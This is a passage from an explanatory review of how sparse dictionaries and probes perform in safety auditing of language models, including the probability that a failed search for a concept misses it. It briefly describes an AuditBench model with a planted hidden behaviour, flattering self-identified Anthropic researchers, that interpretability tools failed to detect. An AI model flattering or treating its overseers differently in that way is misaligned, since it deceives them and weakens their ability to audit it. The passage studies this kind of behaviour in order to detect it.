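Marks is right about the classifiers that use a few latents, and the DeepMind team itself came to doubt that even an ideal dictionary should beat a linear probe on new data. But his objection does not apply to their test of a linear probe trained on the dictionary's whole reconstruction. If the dictionary missed nothing, the reconstruction would equal the original activation, and this probe would do as well as one trained on the original. It did 0.002 worse on familiar kinds of request and 0.048 worse on new ones. The dictionary had therefore lost or distorted information about harmful intent, and a test on familiar data alone would barely have shown it.

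Marks considers it fairer to let someone read the descriptions and remove irrelevant latents from a classifier. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, he and his colleagues used this approach to remove the influence of gender from a profession classifier without using gender labels. This requires only a dictionary that covers gender well. He acknowledges that deleting gendered words from the text also works well, so the task was easier than it had seemed.

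Kantamneni and colleagues tried something similar on three datasets, using a language model to classify latents as relevant or irrelevant. Removing those classified as irrelevant raised the AUROC on altered test data by 0.024 on one dataset and 0.052 on another, much less than the alteration had lowered it.

A few well-chosen neurons can also be enough for detection and steering, and they require no dictionary. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons by what activates them and what they add to the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods did.

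### Claiming that something is absent

Some researchers hoped to use dictionaries to list everything a model represents and check that nothing dangerous is on the list. Marks calls this plan "enumerative safety". It requires high coverage because a concept with no latent looks the same as a concept the model doesn't have.

Suppose we think there is a probability $p$ that a model represents some concept. If it does, our search will find a latent for it with probability $q$, and if it doesn't, the search will find nothing. After an unsuccessful search, the probability that the concept is there is

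$$\frac{p(1-q)}{1-pq}$$

For London's boroughs, the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary would give a $q$ of about 0.6 at best. If $p = 0.5$, an unsuccessful search lowers the probability only to 29%. Lowering it to 1% would require a $q$ of about 0.99.

The dictionary's coverage is only one part of $q$. The dictionary must have a latent for the concept, our prompts must bring the concept up, the latent must fire, and we must recognise it from its description. If each of these has a 90% chance, given the ones before it, then $q$ is only about 0.66. A high explanation score helps only with the last step. We can't get $q$ from variance explained or compute-equivalent loss either, because a dictionary can score well on both and still lack a latent for a rare concept.

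We can estimate $q$ by searching for things we already know are there, as *AuditBench* does with planted behaviours. The SAE helped the agent find the scepticism about regulation, but half of the runs still missed it. Another version of the model gave only positive feedback to people who said they were Anthropic researchers. Neither the SAE nor any other tool that used the model's internal activity helped the agent find this. The 50 general prompts may never have triggered the behaviour. The dictionary, which was released for the original Llama model, may also have had no latents for what the later training added.

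In the DeepMind experiment, no single latent represented harmful intent well, but a linear probe could detect it from the activations almost perfectly. So even when we know exactly what to look for, failing to find a latent for a concept doesn't show that the information is absent. If we can collect labelled examples of the concept, a probe is a better test of whether the information is present, although it doesn't show that the model uses it. Without examples, we have to rely on the units we can find.

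Neurons don't solve this problem either. Someone reading descriptions of single neurons in Gemma 3 4B could wrongly conclude that the model had no representation of common word pairs, because no single neuron isolated them. Claiming that a model lacks a representation therefore requires units that are both complete and readable.

Auditors can at least report how much lies outside their dictionary. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) proposes comparing a model with a fixed set of latents learned from a panel of reference models, and reporting whatever that set doesn't cover as a separate signal. An auditor can use this signal to detect that something is missing, but can't tell from a large value whether the missing part is dangerous.

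Full decomposition is also no longer the main priority at Anthropic. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says the interpretability team has moved from trying to understand models completely towards monitoring them for misalignment and finding the causes of particular unwanted behaviours, and gives the growing need for such work as a reason.
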